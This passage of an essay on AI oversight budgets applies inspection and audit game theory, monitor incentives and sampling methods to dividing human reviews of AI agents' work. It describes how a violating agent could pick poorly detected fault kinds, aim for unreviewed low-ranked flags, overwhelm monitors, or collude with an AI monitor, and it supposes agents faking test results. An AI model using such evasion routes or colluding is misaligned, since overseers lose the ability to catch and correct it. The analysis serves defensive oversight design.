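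An inspectee who violates on Monday gains 1 with probability 13/14 and loses 9 with probability 1/14, an average gain of 4/14. One who waits until after the inspection gains 1 if it happens before Friday, which also averages 4/14. Under inspector leadership, the inspectee obeys the rules until the inspection is over and then violates, so a violation occurs in 29% of weeks.

If the inspectee could not tell whether the inspection had already happened, the inspector could prevent every violation by choosing one of the five days at random. The chance of detection would be 20% on each day, twice what deterrence requires.

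An overseer of AI agents can easily prevent them from waiting until the reviews run out to commit a violation. Dresher's inspector can detect a violation only by inspecting as it happens, but agents leave records that reviewers can read later, so the overseer can draw the sample after the week's work is complete. However, these later reviews cannot stop a violation before it does harm.

Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last and most valuable completes a bomb. He proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with. An overseer is in a similar position, since nobody knows how many faults have already passed.

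### How many reviews deterrence takes

In the invented week, suppose reviewers read 300 of the 1,079 flagged items at random and recognise 80% of the faults they see. If the monitor flags 80% of violations, the chance of detecting one is

0.8 × (300 / 1,079) × 0.8 = 17.8%.

That is above 10%, so 300 reviews are enough to deter a violator with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9.

But a violator can choose the violation. Monitor recall of 80% is an average over different kinds of fault, and recall for one kind may be only 5%. The chance of detecting that kind is 1.1%. To raise it to 10%, the overseer would also have to sample unflagged work, where 95% of these violations end up. The share s of unflagged items to read comes from

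0.011 + 0.95 × s × 0.8 = 0.10,

which gives 11.7%, or about 11,600 unflagged reviews a week on top of the 300 flagged ones. That is almost 40 times the budget.

The overseer rarely knows the violator's gain and loss, so it may be more useful to ask how large the loss must be for a given set of reviews to deter violations.

| Reviews | Monitor recall for the violation | Chance of detection | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
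|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random flagged items | 80% | 17.8% | 4.6 |
| All 1,079 flagged items | 5% | 4% | 24 |
| 300 random flagged items | 5% | 1.1% | 89 |
| 300 random unflagged items | 5% | 0.23% | 430 |

A small random sample of unflagged work therefore does almost nothing to deter a single violation, though it is better at deterring schemes that need many. If a violator has to place 46 such faults to achieve anything, 300 random reviews have a 10% chance of finding at least one.

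Even for this poorly detected kind of violation, a flagged review contributes almost five times as much to deterrence as an unflagged one. An unflagged review contributes more only if the monitor's recall for the violation is below 1.08%, the share of all work that it flags. An overseer could reach 10% with the fewest reviews by reading every flag before sampling any unflagged work. That would cut the total from about 11,900 reviews to 8,900, which is still far beyond the budget. Improving the monitor on the kinds of fault it detects worst is likely to take much less effort.

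These calculations assume that the overseer never penalises sound work. Rothenstein and Zamir study an environmental inspector whose test can err, for example because of measurement errors or the weather. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, points out that avoiding false alarms is in both players' interest. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an inspectee who may suffer the penalty anyway has less reason to obey. If a share α of sound work receives the penalty, the chance of detection has to reach

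(b + α × d) / (b + d).

With α at 5%, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 14.5%.

### Audit games

The overseer also has to divide reviews among kinds of work that offer a violator different rewards. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation such as a hospital, which checks whether its staff have looked at patients' records without good reason. The auditor can check one of several targets and commits to a probability of checking each. The adversary sees those probabilities and attacks the target with the best average return.

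In the best solution, every target the auditor might check is exactly as attractive to the adversary as the one attacked. Otherwise, the auditor could do better by moving some effort from a less attractive target to the attacked one.

Suppose a week has 1,000 ordinary code changes and 200 changes to access controls, and reviewers can read 80 of them in total. No monitor has screened the changes, and reviewers recognise every fault in those they read. A violator gains 1 from a violation in an ordinary change and 4 from one in an access control change, and loses 9 if caught in either case.

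| How the overseer spends 80 reviews | Ordinary changes read | Access control changes read | Violator's best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 67 | 13 | 3.1 |
| Access control changes only | 0 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Equal average gain from both | 29 | 51 | 0.7 |

Reading only the access control changes deters violations there but lets a violator attack ordinary changes without risk. The last split gives the violator the smallest gain but still doesn't make obeying the rules the better choice, which would take 162 reviews.

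The same reasoning applies to flagged work. Reading flags in order of suspicion finds the most faults when the faults don't depend on how audits are chosen, but reviewers who read only the top 300 flags will never see a violation among the other 779. If violators could arrange to land there, the overseer would have to have some low-ranked flags read at random. If the monitor flags 80% of violations and reviewers recognize 80% of those they read, a 10% chance of detection requires reading about 16% of the low-ranked flags. Reviewers could read the top 155 flags and a random 145 of the other 924. This would protect against this kind of adaptation, but they would see about 48 ordinary faults, a fifth fewer than the 60 in the top 300.

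### Publishing the rule and paying for punishment

Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the audit rule, because the organisation publishes it or the adversary has observed it. They compare this to cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The rule can be public as long as nobody can predict which items the random draw will select.

Publishing detection probabilities helps only if they are high enough. Announcing that reviewers will detect a violation 18% of the time could deter a violator who had guessed 5%, but if the overseer announced a 1% chance for one kind of fault, the violator would learn which kind to choose. An overseer can avoid this by publishing the total number of reviews and stating that every item has some chance of selection, while keeping recall for each kind of fault private. The violator might still discover which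 faults reviewers rarely detect, so the overseer shouldn't count on secrecy when calculating deterrence.

The auditor in this model also chooses how severely to punish. If severity had no downside, a harsh enough penalty could deter violations with even a 0.23% chance of detection. Blocki and colleagues therefore reduce the auditor's payoff as punishment becomes more severe, whether or not anyone commits a violation. In a hospital, for example, heavy fines can create fear and reduce productivity. Including punishment makes the model much harder to solve than similar games without it, but it can still be solved to any desired accuracy in a reasonable computing time.

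For AI agents, a severe response might be to suspend every agent built on the same model after one confirmed violation. The developer would lose useful work during each suspension and would have to keep spare capacity in case of one. Penalising every flag without human review would take fewer human hours and would raise the chance of detection to 80% for the average violation, but in the invented week it would penalise 999 sound items.

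The first model has a single audit resource. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several, each able to check only some targets, as when managers audit only their own staff or when privacy and finance have separate auditors. Similarly, an AI developer's reviewer who can judge a write-up may be unable to judge a change to security code. Suppose 60 of the week's 300 reviews come from security specialists, and only they can check 600 unscreened access control changes. They can read at most 10% of those changes, however many general reviewers the developer adds. If they recognise 80% of faults, the chance of detection is 8%, too low for a loss of 9 if caught to deter a gain of 1.

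### When many agents adapt at once

A violator's chance of detection can also depend on what other violators do. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a large population of people or organisations that report private information to claim a payment. One of their examples is a US benefit for which applicants must have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The authority commits to an audit probability for each possible claim and penalises the false claims it detects. When several stable outcomes are possible, Das and colleagues assume that the claimants settle on the worst one for the authority.

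In their simplest example, half the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone can claim 2, but a false claim costs the claimant 4 if it is audited. If claims are audited with probability p, lying pays 2 − 4p on average and honesty pays 1, so the threshold is an audit probability of 25%. As the probability rises past 25%, the claimants entitled to 1 switch from all lying to all telling the truth, and the authority's payoff jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9. A small cut in audits can therefore have no effect or remove deterrence completely, depending on whether it takes the probability below the threshold.

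With a fixed budget, the number of liars also affects the threshold. Suppose half of all claimants qualify for the higher payment, and the authority can audit 20% of all claimants. If everyone is honest, it can audit 40% of the claims for the higher payment, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the higher payment, it can audit only 20% of those claims, which is too few to deter lying. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable under the same budget. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, universal lying is stable under any audit rule, even one that responds to the claims.

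Something similar could happen to an overseer of AI agents. With 300 random reviews of flagged work and both recalls at 80%, the chance of detecting a violation falls to 10% once there are 1,920 flags. About 1,000 of the week's flags are false alarms, so about 1,150 violations would bring the total to 1,920. Beyond that point, each additional violation makes the others less likely to be detected, even though the monitor works as well as before. An overseer can guard against this by treating a sudden rise in flags as a reason to stop the agents.

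Das and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding an almost optimal set of audit probabilities. If audits have a cost but no fixed limit, and penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments, adjusting the probabilities in response to the claims is no better than fixing them in advance. For an unknown and changing mix of claimants, they provide a learning method whose average shortfall per round, relative to the best fixed rule, shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

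Their best policy sometimes tolerates lying. If most claimants are entitled to the highest payment, for example, auditing enough to keep the rest honest can cost more than it saves. An AI developer might accept some minor violations for the same reason, but should be reluctant to do so if the same behaviour could hide serious ones.

Two assumptions make the results more favourable than an overseer should expect. The first is that audits never err, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work. The second is that harsher penalties have none of the costs that Blocki and colleagues include, so the authority can raise the penalty and reduce audits in proportion without being worse off.

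### When the monitor has its own incentives

The analysis so far treats the monitor as a tool with a known recall. But the monitor could also act strategically, to save effort or to protect the agents it screens. A company faces the same problem when it decides whether to send an expensive outside auditor to follow up on an internal auditor who may be covering for a manager.

If a monitor colludes with an agent, it passes the agent's violations, so reading more flagged work won't expose them. In the invented week, 300 reviews of flagged work no longer provide a 10% chance of detection once the violator believes the monitor is more than 44% likely to pass its violation deliberately. If collusion is certain, people would have to read an eighth of the unflagged pile, or about 12,400 items, to restore that chance. The developer's belief that a trusted monitor doesn't collude therefore saves a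 great deal of human time, but if the belief is wrong, violations would probably go undetected.

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) asks how to make a self-interested monitor look carefully when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what it finds. In his opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that everything matches, he can make that report without counting.

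In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting, so he has to count to be sure of his wage.

Seeded cases can therefore give a monitor a reason to look, as well as measuring recall. Rahman gives real examples, including covert tests of airport screeners and police "integrity tests" in which investigators left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they handed them in.

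Suppose checking a case costs the monitor 1 and a share s of cases are staged. In Rahman's scheme, the monitor receives 1/(1 − s) for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong and 1/s for correctly reporting a staged violation. A monitor that always checks earns 2 on average and spends 1, so it nets the same as a monitor that always gives the same answer, which earns 1 on average and spends nothing. Slightly larger payments make checking the better choice. The payment for finding a staged violation therefore has to be about 100 times the cost of a check if 1% of cases are staged, but only about ten times if 10% are.

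A developer who trains an AI monitor with rewards could set them the way Rahman sets payments. If 1% of training cases contain a fault and each correct answer earns the same reward, a monitor that passes everything earns 99% of the maximum. Under Rahman's scheme, it would earn half. The developer would still need to check that the monitor doesn't flag too much, since faults may be much rarer in real work than in training.

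Staged violations also reduce output, because a worker who shirks on instruction produces nothing. Rahman suggests that the owner could instead ask the worker for something harmless, such as a change in sock colour, and check whether the monitor reports it. A harmless marker in an agent's work could likewise show that the monitor had read the item, but not whether it could recognise a fault.

Rahman also addresses the worry that every monitor needs another monitor above it. Even if checking can reveal a worker's misconduct, the monitor may be able to depart from its instructions undetectably. A departure is undetectable only if the monitor's reports have the same pattern as an obedient monitor's, whatever the worker does, so the reports still reveal the misconduct. The principal, who hires both, therefore needs to discourage only detectable departures, and can do so by staging violations.

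He acknowledges that his scheme has an important weakness, because the monitor can collect its pay without looking if the worker tells it which violations the owner has staged. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a chain in which each guardian monitors another and neighbours can bargain away punishments. He finds that monitoring is impossible if the guardians have no ethical motives and rewards and punishments are limited. Adding more AI monitors would not help under these conditions, but the conditions would no longer hold if any reviewer in the chain were honest. This is one reason to have people read some work that every monitor has passed, and to keep the agents and monitors from knowing which cases are staged.

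### Whether audits can deter an AI agent

All these models assume that the audited party weighs gains against risks. None of them includes a test of whether AI agents do this, which could vary by AI model and by kind of fault. An agent that fakes a test result because it misunderstood the task isn't weighing the risk of an audit.

If an agent does weigh the risk of being caught, deterrence depends on the chance of detection it expects, which may be far from the true one. A developer could measure how agents respond to stated audit rates by telling them, in a closed test environment, that reviewers check 1% of their work in some runs and 50% in others, then comparing how often they break a rule that is harmless to break. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would require about 430 runs at each stated rate. This would take very little human time if software can check whether the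 rule was broken. A fall would show that the agents respond to stated audit rates in the test, but they might not believe the same statement elsewhere, or might respond differently when more is at stake.

It is also unclear what would count as a loss. If reviewers only reject a faulty item, the violator forgoes the gain but loses nothing else, so d is zero and the formula requires a 100% chance of detection. Shutting an agent down, removing its permissions or retraining its model would count as a loss only if the agent took it into account when making choices. Losing the chance to commit later violations isn't enough, because an agent that always obeyed the rules would gain nothing from those violations either. That threat may only persuade an agent to wait for a more valuable opportunity.

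Many agents can run on the same model, which might help the overseer. If 1,000 copies each committed one violation of the poorly detected kind, 300 random reviews of unflagged work would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If a single discovery led the developer to retrain the model, and the copies treated retraining as a shared loss, each copy would weigh the 90% chance that any of them is caught instead of the 0.23% chance that it is caught itself. But a copy that cared only about its own task would have no reason to consider whether other copies are caught.

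Audits can also shape the behaviour of a model that has no foresight, but only if the developer uses the results to train it. Suppose a faked test result earns a reward of 1 when it passes and a penalty of 9 when reviewers find it. At a 5% chance of detection, faking earns 0.5 on average, so training would tend to reinforce it over an alternative that earns zero. Above 10%, training would tend to discourage it. The condition is the same as in the inspection game, though the model doesn't have to calculate the payoffs itself. The weakness is also the same, because training could suppress the kinds of fault that reviewers find while reinforcing those they miss.

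A developer can reduce the gain from a violation as well as increase the chance of detecting it. If isolating the agents' environment or requiring approval for dangerous actions cut the gain from 1 to 0.1, with the loss still at 9, the detection threshold would fall from 10% to 1.1%. The 300 reviews of flagged work would then be just enough, even for the kind of violation that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, and the developer would not need the 11,600 extra reviews a week. Isolation and approval also limit the damage if the agent ignores the chance of detection.

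Even if audits do not deter faults, reviews still catch them and random samples still measure how common they are. The overseer would then have less reason to give up catching 12 of the 60 faults in the top 300 flags to read low-ranked items. Drawing samples after the work is complete would still be worthwhile, because it takes no extra effort and protects against agents that do adapt.

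## Dividing the hours: methods and a worked budget

Each extra hour spent on one kind of review usually achieves less than the hour before it. The flags at the top of the queue contain the most faults, and the first few seeded cases can expose a broken monitor almost as well as the next few dozen. An overseer should therefore compare what the last hour spent on each kind of review achieves. If the last hour on flagged code finds one fault and the last hour on flagged experiments finds two, moving hours from code to experiments will catch more faults.

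Economists call the benefit of the last hour spent on a use its marginal value. A fixed budget does the most good when every use has the same marginal value, because moving an hour from one use to another then can't raise the total. If even the first hour spent on some use is worth less than the last hour spent elsewhere, that use should get no hours.

This rule is easy to apply when every use catches faults. But a seeded case catches no real faults, and a random sample of unflagged work catches almost none. They provide information, which is valuable only if it can change what the overseer does:

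value of a test = chance that it changes a decision × average gain when it does.

A test is worth nothing if the developer would keep using the same monitor whatever the result. Otherwise, its value depends on failures that may never have happened, so the overseer has to guess how likely they are and how much damage they would do.

### Neyman allocation

Statisticians have an exact answer to a narrower problem, which is how to divide reviews among groups of items to get the most precise estimate of the total number of faults. If group j has N_j items and a share p_j of them is faulty, the standard deviation within the group is S_j = √(p_j × (1 − p_j)). Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, sets

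reviews for group j = total reviews × (N_j × S_j) / (sum of N × S over all groups).

A group gets more reviews if it is large or if its items are mixed. A group in which every item is sound needs almost none, because one item shows what the rest are like.

The formula follows from the rule of equal marginal value. Each group adds about N_j² × S_j² / n_j to the variance of the estimate, where n_j is the number of reviews the group receives. One more review reduces that amount by about N_j² × S_j² / n_j², and this reduction is the same for every group when n_j is proportional to N_j × S_j.

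In the first invented week, the most precise estimate requires a very different division from the one that catches the most faults.

| Group | Items | Faults | Reviews to catch the most faults | Reviews under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 flags | 100 | 35 | 100 | 9 |
| Next 200 flags | 200 | 25 | 200 | 12 |
| Last 779 flags | 779 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Unflagged work | 98,921 | 20 | 0 | 257 |
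| Faults caught | | | 60 | About 5 |

Neyman allocation assigns 86% of the reviews to unflagged work because that group is so large, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of about 94 faults when the true total is 100. An overseer who used this allocation would give up 55 of the 60 faults and still not know within a week whether the total was nearer 50 or 200.

The formula also requires fault rates that the overseer doesn't know in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for this. Reviewers first read a pilot sample of about ten items from each group, and the overseer uses the results to divide the remaining reviews. The method adds half an error to each count so that a group with no errors in the pilot isn't treated as perfect. This works when errors are common. In the invented week, a clean pilot of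 ten unflagged items would give an estimated fault rate of 4.5%, over 200 times the true rate, and nearly all the remaining reviews would go to unflagged work. Records from earlier weeks are a better starting point.

### Sorting by confidence

Choi and colleagues also tested how much the division matters. They simulated an auditor who could check only some of the models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions with known correct answers. Each model had rated its confidence in every answer from 1 to 100. The auditor grouped the answers into bands by confidence and took a stratified sample. The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times for each of five budgets.

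For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the text questions correctly, a budget of 200 checks gave these typical errors in the estimated accuracy.

| Division of 200 checks | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal number from each band | 4.56 percentage points |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation, with the true error rates known | 2.41 points |

A plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sampling each confidence band in proportion to its size helped a little, but sampling equal numbers from each band was only as accurate as a plain random sample of about 75. GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers similar confidence levels, so equal sampling left too few checks for the band that held most of the answers.

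Neyman allocation barely improved on proportional sampling here, but it can help more when faults are rare and concentrated. In the earlier example of unflagged work sorted by suspicion score, it cut the standard deviation from 81 faults to 64.

The models were often far too confident, but the estimates were still accurate on average because the auditor used the models' confidence only to sort answers. An overseer can likewise sort work by a monitor's scores without trusting them as probabilities.

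Choi and colleagues also examined a way to estimate accuracy without checking a random sample of answers. An AI judge marks all the answers, and people check only enough of its verdicts to measure its error rates. The overseer then corrects the judge's count. For a monitor with recall r and false-positive rate f, the correction is

base rate = (share of work flagged − f) / (r − f).

In the first invented week, this gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the overseer believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, the result would be 0.23%, more than double the true rate. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 items that people have confirmed to be sound.

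The method rarely saved human labels, even when errors were common. Eight models judged one another's answers, and only six of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. No pair did on a second set of questions that included images. Both comparisons favoured the judges by assuming unlimited free verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but measuring Sonnet's error rates well enough would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will usually be right about an accurate model, but its verdicts reveal little about how many answers are wrong.

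### Active statistical inference

Instead of sorting items into groups, an overseer can give each item its own chance of human review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this while keeping the estimate valid. A model first predicts the correct label for every item. People then label some of the items, with a higher chance of selection where the model is more likely to be wrong. The estimate starts from the average prediction and corrects it with the errors that people find:

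estimate = average over all items of [prediction + (true label − prediction) / chance of selection],

where the correction is zero for items that nobody labelled.

Suppose the monitor estimates a 10% chance that an item is faulty, and the rule gives the item a 5% chance of review. If a reviewer finds a fault, the correction adds 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 faults to the estimated total. If the item is sound, the correction subtracts 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. On average, these corrections cancel out if one in ten such items is faulty, and otherwise move the estimate towards the true total. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the monitor is, provided that every item has some chance of review and reviewers judge correctly.

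The best probability of selecting an item for audit is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that item. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this typical error equals the standard deviation that Neyman allocation uses.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey, census and protein data. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 US election, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than a conventional random sample. It needed only about 25% fewer than a method that used the same predictions but chose people at random, so most of the reduction came from using predictions. On census data, choosing whom to label made a bigger difference, with over 60% fewer labels needed than with random choice.

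The estimate can be much less precise when the model is confident and wrong. In one test, Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten survey responses, and choosing people by its uncertainty then did worse than choosing them at random. For a monitor, the danger is faulty work that it scores as almost certainly sound. If a reviewer finds a fault in an item that had a one in 20,000 chance of review, that one fault adds about 20,000 to the estimated total.

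Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing their rule with uniform random selection. In the invented week, a uniform rule gives every item a 0.3% chance of review. If half of the selection is uniform, every item has at least a 0.15% chance, so no single fault can add more than about 670 to the estimate.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from the data. They use an early batch of labels to estimate how reliable the uncertainty scores are, and move closer to uniform selection when the scores are poor. In large samples, the result is never less precise than uniform selection if the overseer can estimate the model's errors well. They also tested the method on texts that GPT-4o had labelled, using its stated confidence to choose which ones people should check. Selecting by confidence alone often gave very imprecise estimates,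 because some of an overconfident model's mistakes have almost no chance of being selected. The mixture was almost never worse than either uniform or confidence-based selection. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the selection rule itself from data.

These methods would make an overseer's random reviews more efficient, but rare faults would still be hard to estimate. Even if the monitor's probabilities exactly matched the fault rates in the invented week, an estimate from 300 reviews would have a standard deviation of about 94.

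### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used separate audits to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much there is. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. Operational audits target returns that look likely to understate tax and usually examine specific issues. The National Research Program draws a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and tax credits, and examines each almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train the model that selects returns for operational audits.

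Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the known results of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an agency that could choose 600 returns a year to audit from over 10,000. In the simulation, results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice.

| How the agency chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
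|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted understatement | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the paper's own method, groups tax returns by predicted understatement. It picks groups with larger predictions more often, then draws a return at random from the chosen group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the agency can weight the results to get an estimate that is right on average. A setting controls how strongly the method favours the riskiest groups.

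The method recovered over three times as much as random audits and only 7% less than pure targeting, a difference that could be due to chance. But its estimates varied 1.7 times as much as those from random audits. The first two methods in the table had steadier estimates because they relied on a model's predictions for all returns, but this also biased the estimates. The IRS prioritizes unbiased estimates, so Henderson and colleagues consider those two methods unsuitable.

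The compromise would be harder for AI oversight. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200, so the agency could learn a lot from a few hundred audits, but in the invented week only one item in 1,000 is faulty.

Still, the overseer can copy the basic design, in which reviewers always read the most suspicious items and every other item, including the lower-ranked flags, has a known chance of selection. If reviewers read the top 200 flags and draw their random sample only from unflagged work, the other 879 flags have no chance of review, and the estimate leaves out about 32 faults.

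Henderson and colleagues noted that the random programme's sample was shrinking, and critics object that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe. The IRS has since piloted an AI system to choose the sample more efficiently, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO's updates show that by August 2025 the IRS had finished documenting its annual sampling method but had not finished evaluating the redesign. It had also paused work on a process for validating the AI models because of competing priorities.

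The IRS's examination and collection workforce also shrank from 27,217 in autumn 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and that audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. These figures cover audits in general, but a staff shortage makes it tempting to cut random audits first, since each recovers less money.

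Even line-by-line audits miss a great deal. GAO reports that the IRS adjusts the results of its random audits for what examiners fail to detect, which raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By that estimate, examiners found only about half of the underreported tax. GAO criticised the IRS for not having studied why, and the IRS has been developing a new method. An overseer who estimates the faults in agents' work from a random sample needs a similar correction for the faults that reviewers miss.

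### Dividing the 300 reviews

If the overseer assigns all 300 reviews in the first invented week to the top-ranked flags, reviewers find 60 faults. Suppose the overseer instead assigns 200 to the top flags, 50 to seeded cases and 50 to a random sample of the work nobody has otherwise read. The 200 flags contain 47 or 48 faults and the random reviews add almost none, so reviewers find 12 or 13 fewer faults a week. If reviewers recognise only 70% of faults, they find 42 under the first plan and 33 under the second, a loss of about nine.

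In this split, each seeded case counts as one review, which is reasonable if writing and confirming a case takes about as long as reviewing an item. If a case takes three times as long, the same hours produce only about 17 new cases a week, and the overseer has to reuse older ones to reach 50.

The 50 seeded cases would reveal a large drop in the monitor's recall within a week. Suppose the overseer investigates in any week when the monitor catches fewer than 30. A monitor with 80% recall would trigger an investigation by chance less than once in 50 years. If its recall fell to 40%, it would trigger one in 99.7% of weeks. A fall to 70% would trigger one in only about one week in 20, so the overseer would have to combine several weeks' results to detect it.

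The 50 random reviews could find a kind of fault that nobody expected and the monitor misses. If the fault affects 2% of items, there is a 64% chance of finding an example in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. If it affects 0.1%, reaching a 95% chance takes 60 weeks. These times assume that reviewers always recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise it 70% of the time, reaching a 95% chance of finding the 2% fault takes just over four weeks.

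### Is the information worth 12 faults a week?

Reviewers find one fault in every eight of the last 100 items on the ranked list, so replacing 50 of those reviews with either seeded cases or random reviews leaves about six of the list's faults unfound each week. To compare this loss with what the seeded cases or random reviews might prevent, the overseer has to assume how long a problem would otherwise last. Suppose someone would discover it by other means after ten weeks, and the developer fixes it as soon as anyone discovers it.

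If the monitor's recall fell to 40%, reviewers of the top 300 flags would find about 30 faults a week instead of 60. They would notice the drop, but they couldn't tell from flagged work alone whether the monitor had got worse or the agents had improved. With the seeded test, they could tell after one week, which would avoid nine weeks of reduced detection and about 270 missed faults.

| Problem | Reviews that could reveal it | Faults caught or prevented each time | How often it must occur to justify the reviews |
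|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor recall falls from 80% to 40% | 50 seeded cases a week | 270 | Once in 43 weeks |
| An unforeseen fault in 2% of items | 50 random reviews a week | 17,000 | Once in 50 years |
| An unforeseen fault in 0.1% of items | 50 random reviews a week | 190 | Once in 31 weeks |

The random sample is easily worth the hours it takes if widespread unforeseen faults are at all likely. The table counts all faults as equally harmful, though, and a common fault may be minor. If each instance of the 2% fault did only a hundredth of the usual damage, the fault would have to arise about once in 27 weeks for the sample to be worthwhile. The benefit is much smaller for the rarer fault because the sample would usually fail to find an example within the ten weeks.

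The same reasoning can show when a use has too many hours. If the overseer ran 25 seeded cases instead of 50 and investigated when the monitor caught fewer than 15, the test would still detect a fall in recall to 40% in 97% of weeks, with a false alarm about once in 180 weeks. The second 25 cases add only about three percentage points to the chance of detecting a large fall, and the overseer could catch about three real faults in the time they take. They are worth keeping mainly if smaller falls also matter.

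### When the split should change

The split of 200, 50 and 50 is a starting point for a monitor with a moderate record. Like the splits below, it is a judgement. The fault counts use the first invented week and assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

| Situation | Flagged | Seeded | Random | Faults caught | Use that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50 | 50 | 47 or 48 | |
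| New monitor | 150 | 100 | 50 | 41 | Seeded cases, because nobody knows its recall |
| Long-tested monitor, no recent changes | 250 | 25 | 25 | 54 | Flagged work, because further tests are unlikely to change a decision |
| Suspected shared blind spots | 150 | 25 | 125 | 41 | Random samples, because test authors may miss the same faults as the monitor |
| Agents that may adapt to audits | 250, of which 154 at random | 25 | 25 | 41 | Random reviews of lower-ranked flags, because a violator could aim for them |
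| Irreversible harm | 150 | 25 | 25 | 41 | Approval before the action, with the other 100 reviews |
| Research items that take a day to review | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 or 4 | The highest-ranked flags, because a few reviews measure very little |

For a new monitor, 100 seeded cases a week narrow the margin of error on recall from 11 percentage points to 8, and three weeks of cases narrow it to about 4.5. The overseer can then return to the starting point. The overseer should move a long-tested monitor back to the row for new monitors after any change that would trigger tighter inspection, such as an update to the agents.

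If the overseer suspects that the monitor and the people or models who write its tests overlook the same things, adding seeded cases would only make a misleading figure more precise. With 125 random reviews a week, a fault in 2% of items has a 92% chance of turning up in the first week. A fault in 0.1% of items takes about 24 weeks to find.

The target in the row for adaptive agents is a 10% chance of detection, which deters a violator who would gain 1 if missed and lose 9 if caught. Reviewers read the top 96 flags and a random 154 of the rest. Randomly sampling unflagged work deters little, so reviewers sample only enough of it to keep looking for common faults. Whether AI agents respond to audits is unknown, and guarding against the possibility means finding 12 or 13 fewer faults than in the long-tested row.

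When harm is irreversible, approval beforehand can be worth more than any later review. But 100 approvals a week will cover only a short list of actions. If agents request more approvals than that, the developer has to either make them wait or block some kinds of action.

### Reviews that take a day

300 reviews at 20 minutes each take 100 hours, or about 12 working days. If every item is an experiment or analysis that takes a day to check, the overseer can review 12 a week. The top 12 flags would contain about four faults.

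One random review a week adds up to 13 in a quarter, which gives a 95% chance of finding an example of a problem that affects a fifth of research items. These reviews would almost certainly miss a problem that affects one in 1,000. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are close to this scale and also look for widespread failures. One new seeded case a week is too few for a weekly test, but the overseer can keep the cases and have about 50 after a year. Running the monitor on all of them after each update would take little human time.

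With so few reviews, it matters more which items they go to. A flawed experiment does more damage if many later ones rely on its result. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to take this into account when several AI agents work together and pass results to one another. The weight of each output is

weight = rounds since the last audit of its author × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

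Suppose a round is a week. An analysis by an agent last audited three weeks ago, with 20 later items depending on it, has a weight of 63. A write-up by an agent last audited ten weeks ago, with one later item depending on it, has a weight of 20. The method then chooses the audits that most reduce the total weight of unchecked work that other work depends on, and recalculates after each choice so that two audits don't cover the same work.

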